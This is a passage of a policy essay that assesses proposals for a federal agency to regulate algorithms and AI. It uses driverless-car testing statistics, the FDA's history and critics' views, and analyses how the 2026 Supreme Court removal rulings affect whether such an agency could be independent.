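If a car's true rate were exactly 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the chance of it having none in *m* hundred million miles of testing would be e^(−1.13*m*). That chance falls to 5% when 1.13*m* reaches 3.0, which makes *m* about 2.65. A car with no fatal accidents in testing therefore has to drive about 265 million miles to pass. With one fatal accident, it has to drive about 420 million. Many good cars would also fail the test, since a car with half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of driving 265 million miles without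 a fatal accident.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock had already shown that demonstrating a car's reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They expected existing fleets to need decades or even centuries to drive that far, and concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car safe before its release. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Tutt does not mention their report.

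Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, but says this is still too few to test for a difference in deaths. Waymo would not meet Tutt's standard either, because one of its driverless cars was involved in a fatal collision in January 2025, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents.

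Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Tutt's standard is stricter than it looks. His 1.13 appears to be a rate of deaths per mile driven by all vehicles, but he applies it to the accidents a single maker's cars are involved in. In Waymo's example of this mismatch, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. Tutt also counts accidents that are someone else's fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes, many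 of which involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

His national averages are also a poor standard for city driving. Waymo's cars have 67 injury-causing crashes per 100 million miles, compared with an estimated 377 for human drivers in the same areas. Tutt's limit is 80 injuries, and one crash can injure several people, so a fleet far safer than the drivers around it might still exceed it.

An agency could fix the benchmark more easily than the order of events, because Waymo drove most of those miles while running a taxi service. Humanoid Liability puts Waymo's total at 96 million miles in June 2025, so Waymo added about 175 million in the following year. At that pace 265 million miles takes eighteen months, but a company that had to wait for approval before carrying passengers could hardly drive that much. Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software, and the count would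 restart with each new version if each needed its own proof.

Approval before sale would have to rest mainly on other evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car's mileage as the only thing known about it. He and his colleagues instead calculate how much the miles add to the confidence a developer already had, though he says strong claims remain hard to prove.

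Tutt's conditional approvals fit this situation better than his fatality standard does. An agency could approve a car for a few cities based on simulations and closed tests, then widen the approval as the car accumulates miles. A regulator can also narrow the conditions. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo off its freeways as an "imminent hazard" after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so its good record was little evidence of its safety on them.

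### Why not the states or existing agencies?

Tutt concedes that state courts adapted the law to the car, and that states can try different rules and copy the ones that work. He also reports three common criticisms of federal agencies: they pursue a narrow mission regardless of side effects, they react to whatever is in the news, and they treat similar risks differently. He replies that the critics recommend more expertise and more insulation from politics, which a new agency could have, and that industries can capture state legislatures as well. His main argument is that algorithms cross state borders, and fifty sets of safety rules would probably hold back innovation. Companies would prefer one standard, especially if it protected them from state lawsuits. That protection would leave victims with fewer ways to get compensation, a drawback he doesn't weigh.

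The California order complicates this argument. After a state regulator acted on a specific danger, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). One state's officials had brought about a single national practice.

Tutt argues against leaving algorithms to existing agencies because two regulators might treat the same algorithm differently in a car and in a drone, and neither would learn from the other. He borrows his main argument from Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, whose article *Making Credit Safer* had called for what became the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They found that the bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but not the motivation, because their main job was to keep banks profitable. The FTC had the motivation but lacked the authority, whereas a single agency would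 have both.

The argument applies only partly to NHTSA. Bank regulators had a conflict of interest, but NHTSA exists to make roads safer, and Tutt gives no evidence that it lacks the will to regulate driverless cars. He notes that in 2016 NHTSA issued guidance close to what his own agency would produce, and that it might ask Congress for the power to approve technology before it reached the road. He does doubt NHTSA's expertise, but that is the same concern Calo used to argue for an advisory commission. Tutt also wavers on how much power the new agency needs. At one point he says it would be useful even if other agencies kept primary control over their own fields, but a few pages later he wants it to have "ultimate authority over algorithmic safety" in every product.

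### The FDA's powers in another agency's structure

Tutt says that regulating algorithms requires political independence, but the FDA is not an independent agency. It is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and the president can dismiss its commissioner at will. Tutt's proposed agency would have the FDA's power to approve products but a different structure.

Tutt points to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose single director could be removed only for cause. The bureau could write rules and bring cases before its own judges or in the ordinary courts without relying on the Justice Department. He calls it "remarkably nimble, powerful, scalable, and effective". One person can decide faster than a commission, and he thinks the limit on removal would give that person the same insulation from politics that a commission has. He admits that concentrating so much authority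 invites regulatory capture, but he expects spreading it out to cause incoherence and inaction.

In *PHH Corp. v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2016), a federal appeals court had already held that this structure, a single director with removal protection, was unconstitutional. Tutt addresses the ruling in two footnotes, saying that if it survived appeal, an independent agency would need a commission like those of the SEC and the FTC. That fallback depended on *Humphrey's Executor*, which the Supreme Court overruled in June 2026.

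The FDA's example complicates the case for independence. If the FDA is as effective as Tutt believes, then an agency can judge products well even when the president can dismiss its commissioner. One could reply that the FDA's reputation protects it, because a president who forced through a drug against its scientists' advice would suffer politically. A new agency would have no such reputation and might need legal protection more. Tutt doesn't make this argument or explain why his agency needs independence when the FDA, its model, lacks it.

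### What the FDA's history supports

Tutt uses the FDA's history to answer people who think regulation is premature or harmful. Congress passed the first federal food and drug law in 1906, after a scandal over adulterated products. The law set rules on purity and labelling, but anyone could still sell almost any drug that contained no narcotics.

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, in diethylene glycol to make it taste better. The company didn't test the mixture for toxicity. Diethylene glycol is a poison used as antifreeze, and more than a hundred people died. The next year Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale.

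In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale abroad. The FDA delayed approval for a year because the company's claims did not match even its animal tests. During that year doctors discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It disabled thousands of children worldwide but only a handful in the United States, where the law had let the company hand out tens of thousands of doses as "experiments". Congress then imposed strict rules on clinical trials.

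Tutt concludes that Congress should create an agency for algorithms before they cause a similar disaster. But by his account, Congress expanded the FDA's powers only after people had died or been seriously injured. This history supports acting early but also gives reason to doubt that Congress will. It also omits the drawbacks of regulation, since he describes no useful drug that patients had to wait for.

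The sulfanilamide deaths have little to do with unpredictable products, because the FDA already knew that diethylene glycol was deadly and the most basic test would have revealed it. Thalidomide is closer to Tutt's worry about hidden failures. It is also his best evidence, because the FDA already had the power to withhold approval and used it to keep the drug off the American market. But the case also shows how a company can get around that power by calling distribution an experiment. An algorithm agency would face the same problem with driverless cars, which need hundreds of millions of miles on public roads before their safety can be established.

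### Price's case against relying on prior approval

Price (2017), a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* that even the FDA should not rely mainly on prior approval for medical algorithms. These programs might diagnose skin cancer from a photograph or recommend a dose of insulin. In 2014 the FDA had proposed stricter control of tests that laboratories develop for their own use, and had named non-transparent algorithms as a possible risk factor. Price expected many such algorithms to end up in the class that needs full approval, usually with clinical trials.

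One of his objections is that an algorithm can be opaque without being dangerous. An algorithm that predicts baldness from thousands of genes, for example, might be impossible to explain but harmless. The objection applies equally to Tutt's scale, which ranks algorithms by how hard they are to predict and explain.

Another problem is that approval is designed for products that stay the same. Price imagined a program that tells a hospital which patients to discharge when beds run short. Later data show that one of the factors it uses reflected a quirk of the original patients. The hospital should remove that factor at once, but under the usual procedure the change might need new trials and a new approval. Price also thought the FDA lacked expertise in algorithms, and that heavy costs would deter developers, whose patent protection is weaker than that of drug companies.

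Price wanted medical algorithms to be regulated. He cites a study that found that two-thirds of apps for calculating insulin doses risked giving a wrong dose. Laboratories ran another test, meant to predict patients' response to statins, more than 150,000 times before anyone confirmed that it had no predictive value. He would keep fairly strict review for algorithms that decide on surgery or chemotherapy, and require only registration for low-risk ones. The FDA would then monitor how algorithms performed in use and make developers disclose information to hospitals, doctors and insurers, so that those groups could check the algorithms too. He suggests that the FDA might certify developers instead of reviewing each product, much as another federal agency certifies laboratories.

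Price and Tutt disagree less than their titles suggest, since Tutt's agency would exempt most algorithms and could approve others with conditions. They differ over whether the main check should come before or after a product is sold. Price's preference for monitoring after sale suits software that changes often, and Waymo's record shows how much a regulator can learn from products already in use. But such monitoring finds many faults only after they have hurt someone. A hospital may spot a bad insulin program after a few wrong doses, but Tutt's examples of dangerous uses include keeping the power grid running, where the first serious failure could be disastrous.

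## How the proposals were received, and what became of agency independence (2016–2026)

Two reports in the autumn of 2016 agreed with Calo that the government needed more people who understood AI, but neither supported a general AI regulator.

The White House had asked the public for comments that June and received 161 responses. Most commenters thought broad regulation of AI research or practice was inadvisable, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wanted agencies to adapt existing rules. The council, which coordinates science policy across the government, similarly said that where a regulator already covered a risk, officials should first ask whether its rules were adequate.

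The council also wrote that agencies need technical experts of their own, at a senior level and at every stage of rulemaking. Calo had identified the same need, but the council's solution was to hire or borrow people. A federal programme lets agencies take staff on temporary assignment from universities, states and research centres. This costs less than a commission and lets engineers work alongside the officials who write the rules. But borrowed engineers eventually return to their employers. Calo's main reason for a separate body was that it could study cars, drones and surgical robots together, which engineers spread across many agencies would not do.

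The FAA meanwhile became a weaker example for Calo in August 2016, when its first general rule for small commercial drones took effect. The agency had written the rule without help from a robotics commission. But the rule kept drones below 400 feet, in daylight and within the operator's sight, and banned flights over people, so it was still of little use to a company that wanted to deliver parcels.

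A month before the White House report, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first findings of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI. They agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, because nobody has a clear definition of it and the risks differ so much between fields. They still understood the temptation to create bodies that would set AI standards across many fields. Their first recommendation was to build technical expertise at all levels of government. Without it, they wrote, officials may block a promising product or take the industry's word and approve a dangerous one.

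Calo was one of the seventeen authors, and the panel cited his white paper when it said that regulators would need greater expertise. He could sign without contradicting himself because the commission he proposed would make no rules, at least at first. The panel's conclusion is a much stronger objection to Tutt's proposal, since his agency would regulate algorithms in every industry.

The panel also raised a problem for Scherer's proposal. Programmers often build software from components that several suppliers wrote without a particular use in mind. The panel thought it unworkable to hold every supplier to the standards of the most dangerous use, and unwise to let dangerous systems use unchecked components. Scherer's rules would make everyone who developed an uncertified system strictly liable, which might include volunteers who wrote a small part of it years earlier. Tutt's proposal partly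 avoids the problem because his agency would approve an algorithm for a particular use.

Both reports dealt with programs that each did one job. The White House thought it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within twenty years. A single model may now summarise medical records, draft contracts and write trading software, while the health, legal and financial regulators each see only the part of its work in their own field. That strengthens the case for a shared body of experts, though not necessarily for one that must approve every use.

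### Speed, updates and private control

In *Administering Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Alicia Solow-Niederman, then a fellow at Harvard Law School, argued that Calo's federal robotics commission and Tutt's "FDA for algorithms" would both be "of limited utility". Solow-Niederman reasoned that AI is fast, complex and unpredictable, which strains regulators' usual methods, and that large private companies dominate its development.

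She explained the comparison with drugs in a 2020 podcast interview, *Holding Algorithms Accountable*, from the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy. A drug takes years and a lot of money to develop, and its maker can't easily change the molecule afterwards. Companies update algorithms all the time, and often should, because an algorithm trained on old data makes worse predictions. She called the conflict between approval before sale and proper maintenance of an algorithm "irreconcilable".

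Price had made a similar objection about medical algorithms. Solow-Niederman objected to approval as a solution for all algorithms, but Tutt would exempt most of them. For the others, an agency could approve a range of future changes along with the product. The maker of a hospital program could then retrain it on data from new patients without applying again, but could not remove a safety check. This would work less well for a general-purpose model, because the next version may have abilities that neither the company nor the agency expected. Scherer's certificates have the same problem, which his shorter review for new versions would reduce but not eliminate.

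Her point about private control is harder to answer. A national commission had asked for $2 billion of federal AI funding for 2021, which she called "a pittance" compared with what companies were spending. An approval agency would depend on those companies for most of its evidence. Calo's "handful of engineers" would be badly outnumbered, though a government that knows too little about AI has a reason to hire them.

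Solow-Niederman preferred to regulate the data that go into algorithms. Her example was Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition tool from photographs it collected on the internet. Approval before sale would have come too late for people who objected to the company using their pictures at all.

But rules on data would miss other harms, including one she described herself. An Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman walking with a bicycle after its software failed to recognise her. Better training data might have fixed that failure, but Uber had also disabled the car's automatic braking, which data rules would not have prevented. Someone would also have to write and enforce the data rules. Her approach therefore changes what an agency would regulate more than it removes the need for one.

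### The case against licensing

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, responded to Calo's white paper within days. In *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission* (Robohub, 2014), he argued that innovators should be free to proceed unless a thorough cost-benefit analysis shows a clear need for immediate restraints. He also opposed rigid, top-down rules for particular technologies or sectors.

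Calo could have accepted most of Thierer's argument, because he had rejected the precautionary principle and proposed no restraints, but Tutt could not. Thierer wants the government to prove that a product needs restraining, whereas Tutt wants the maker of a dangerous algorithm to prove that it is safe. The two rules may lead to the same decision when the risk is well understood. They differ most over new products, because the side that has to supply the proof will usually fail to do so.

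By 2023 the debate was about licensing AI. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned of a coming "avalanche" of AI regulation. It objected that even the Biden administration's voluntary Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was more like "a bill of regulations" and dwelt on worst cases. The "FDA for Algorithms" in the title is the kind of agency Tutt proposed, and the objection to it has little force against an advisory body.

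Licensing can help large companies, even though it burdens them, by keeping out start-ups. A history of drug disasters won't show this drawback. If an application costs $5 million, a company with billions in revenue can easily pay, but a start-up may have to give up. This was a reason for caution when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for licensing in 2023. Tutt could reply that his agency would leave most algorithms alone and that a small company's car can kill as many people as a large company's. Scherer's scheme would let a start-up sell without a certificate, though it would then face strict liability.

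### What the FDA can teach

In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued that the FDA was most instructive as an example of how to make companies produce information. Companies run drug trials because they can't sell the drug without them, and the public learns things that nobody would otherwise have paid to find out. AI Now thought it would be harder to test whether AI products work, because people disagree about what benefits they should deliver. Tutt's agency would have to find an algorithm effective as well as safe, which is a reasonable requirement for cruise control but hard to apply to a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes.

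Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist whose history of the FDA Tutt relied on, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with the FDA in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They considered approval for the most advanced AI models, whereas Tutt had mostly written about cars, trading programs and hiring software. They found the comparison weak in several places. A regulator would have trouble defining the product. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, which might also spread beyond the model's users. Many different parties build, modify and deploy these systems.

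Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval. They thought better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the problems. The FDA's powers grew in a similar order, from labelling rules to approval.

Their objections are weaker for some of Tutt's examples. A driverless car is a fairly well-defined product, and everyone agrees that a fatal crash is a harm. The difficulty is driving enough miles to test it. For a general-purpose model, an agency would first have to decide which of its many uses and harms to test, and passing those tests would be little evidence about the others.

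### The Supreme Court ends most removal protection

In two steps, the Supreme Court ended most of the removal protection that *Humphrey's Executor* had allowed.

In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court held that Congress could not give for-cause removal protection to the bureau's single director. The decision ruled out Tutt's preferred design, but his fallback, a commission with removal protection, remained permissible for another six years.

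The second step began in March 2025, when President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the FTC. The FTC's statute allowed a president to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, 6–3, in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

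Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who can answer for his subordinates only if he can dismiss them. He found that the FTC used that power when it made binding rules, judged its own cases against companies, and sued companies in federal court. In his view, an agency that carries out a law "against private parties" exercises executive power, whatever Congress calls it. The Court overruled anything in *Humphrey's Executor* that suggested otherwise.

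Roberts also rejected the belief that independence produces government by experts. He wrote that agencies protected from the president often become more obedient to Congress. Scherer had quoted a 1937 complaint about a "headless" fourth branch of government, and Roberts used the same image.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887 and that the Constitution has no provision for removing such officials. She predicted "chaos" while lower courts worked out whom the ruling covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

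On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the Federal Reserve's governors protected. Roberts relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that the president did not control. He argued that the founding generation had wanted to keep monetary policy away from political interference. Justice Barrett, in dissent, saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

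The Federal Reserve is so far the only exception, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) points out. The Service's lawyers think courts may look for similar precedents from the founding era when other officials claim protection from removal. A regulator of robots or algorithms would struggle to find one. Scherer's two examples of protected officials were the Federal Reserve's governors, who keep their protection, and the members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, who probably do not.

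### What the rulings do to the three designs

The Court did not consider any of the three proposals, so their fate has to be inferred from its reasoning.

Tutt's agency is the easiest case because it would set binding standards, refuse approvals and punish violators, powers the Supreme Court would almost certainly regard as executive. Its head, whether a single director or a commission, could therefore have no protection from removal. If Congress included the protection anyway, a court would probably strike it out and leave the rest of the statute in force, as the Supreme Court has done before. The president could then dismiss the people in charge for refusing to approve a favoured company's product.

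Scherer's Board of Governors has a slightly better argument for independence, because nobody would have to apply for a certificate. But the Board would write rules with legal effect, and its staff would make decisions that determined whether an injured person had to prove negligence. The Court called the FTC's power to fill in broad statutes executive "through and through", and the Board would have much the same power over the meaning of "safe". The Board would very probably lose any protection from removal that Congress gave its members. Scherer's Act included no such protection, so its text would need little change.

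Calo's commission might still be allowed to be independent. The Supreme Court said that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". It also said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. The commission's tasks of advising legislators and bringing experts together fit that description well. Its task of advising the FAA or the FDA fits less certainly, because those agencies work for the president, and the Court said that Congress may not "foist" independent agencies on him.

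Calo's first task, funding robotics research, is the most doubtful because choosing who receives federal money under a statute looks like carrying out the law. Judges disagreed about such work in litigation over the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded. A trial judge described the institute as an independent think tank that exercised little or no executive power. An appeals court sided with the government at an early stage of the case, citing the institute's peace-brokering abroad and the grants and fellowships through which it shaped foreign affairs. The comparison is imperfect because robotics grants have less to do with the president's special role in foreign policy.

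The friend-of-the-court briefs Calo proposed carry a smaller risk, because a federal body that files one offers a judge an argument without starting a case or demanding a penalty. But the president might still object if that body contradicted his own lawyers in court.

Congress could reduce these risks by leaving the grants to an existing science agency and placing the commission in the legislative branch. The commission would then resemble the Office of Technology Assessment, which Calo had suggested reviving, but it would be more distant from the regulators it was supposed to help.

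The rulings also affect Calo's hope that the commission would be "the kernel" of a future regulator. Its members might be protected from dismissal while it was purely advisory, but the president could dismiss them once Congress let them make binding rules. The commission would then lose its independence just when companies had most reason to press the White House for favours.

### The insulation that remains

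Fixed terms are still lawful, but they no longer prevent the president from removing an official early. The Court cited with approval James Madison's 1789 proposal for a Treasury official who would serve a set number of years unless the president removed him sooner. A term still has some value because the Senate must consent to the official's reappointment or to any permanent successor.

The Congressional Research Service suggests rules on how a commission votes. Congress could require a quorum, which would let the Senate stop the commission's work by refusing to confirm new members. It could also require more than a simple majority, so that on a commission balanced between the parties, at least one member from the minority would have to agree to any action. The lawyers warn that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act.

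The lack of a quorum would have different effects under the three proposals. Under Tutt's, nobody could sell a new dangerous algorithm while the agency could not approve it. Under Scherer's, makers could keep selling but could not get certificates, so they would face strict liability. Calo's commission would give no advice. A president who wanted to help AI companies would therefore have little reason to leave Tutt's or Scherer's agency without a quorum, and more reason to fill it with friendly appointees.

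Rules about expertise might limit that. Scherer wanted the decision-makers to have education or experience in AI, and such requirements probably survive *Slaughter*, which was about dismissal. They would keep out a donor with no knowledge of the subject, but a president could still replace one qualified engineer with another who shared the president's views.

Funding outside congressional control offers another kind of protection. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court described such funding as part of the Federal Reserve's independence. An AI agency funded by application fees could keep operating even if a hostile Congress refused to fund it. But the fees would not protect its head from removal by the president, and they would give the agency a reason to please its applicants.

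Procedure may matter more than any of these. Congress can require an agency to publish its standards, hold hearings and give reasons for its decisions, and the Supreme Court has never questioned such general rules. Scherer's Board would already publish its safety standards in advance. If the law also made it publish the staff's test results, a president could still dismiss the governors, but everyone could see when their replacements certified a system that had failed. Much would then depend on the staff who ran the tests, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may also affect civil servants' job protection.

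### Where the idea of an agency stands

Politicians still propose new bodies. In June 2026, the month of the *Slaughter* decision, Representative Ro Khanna called for an independent body for AI like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Bailey had cited the same commission as an example of what to avoid in his attack on Calo. If Khanna's body issued licences or binding rules, as the nuclear regulator does, Congress could probably no longer make it legally independent.

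In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ruling makes much less difference to a department than to an independent agency, because presidents could already dismiss department secretaries. House bills have relied on audits or existing offices, which is closer to what the White House recommended in 2016.

These politicians may not have taken their ideas from the three papers, despite the resemblance. Anyone looking for a strict federal regulator to copy could think of the ones for drugs or nuclear power without having read the papers.
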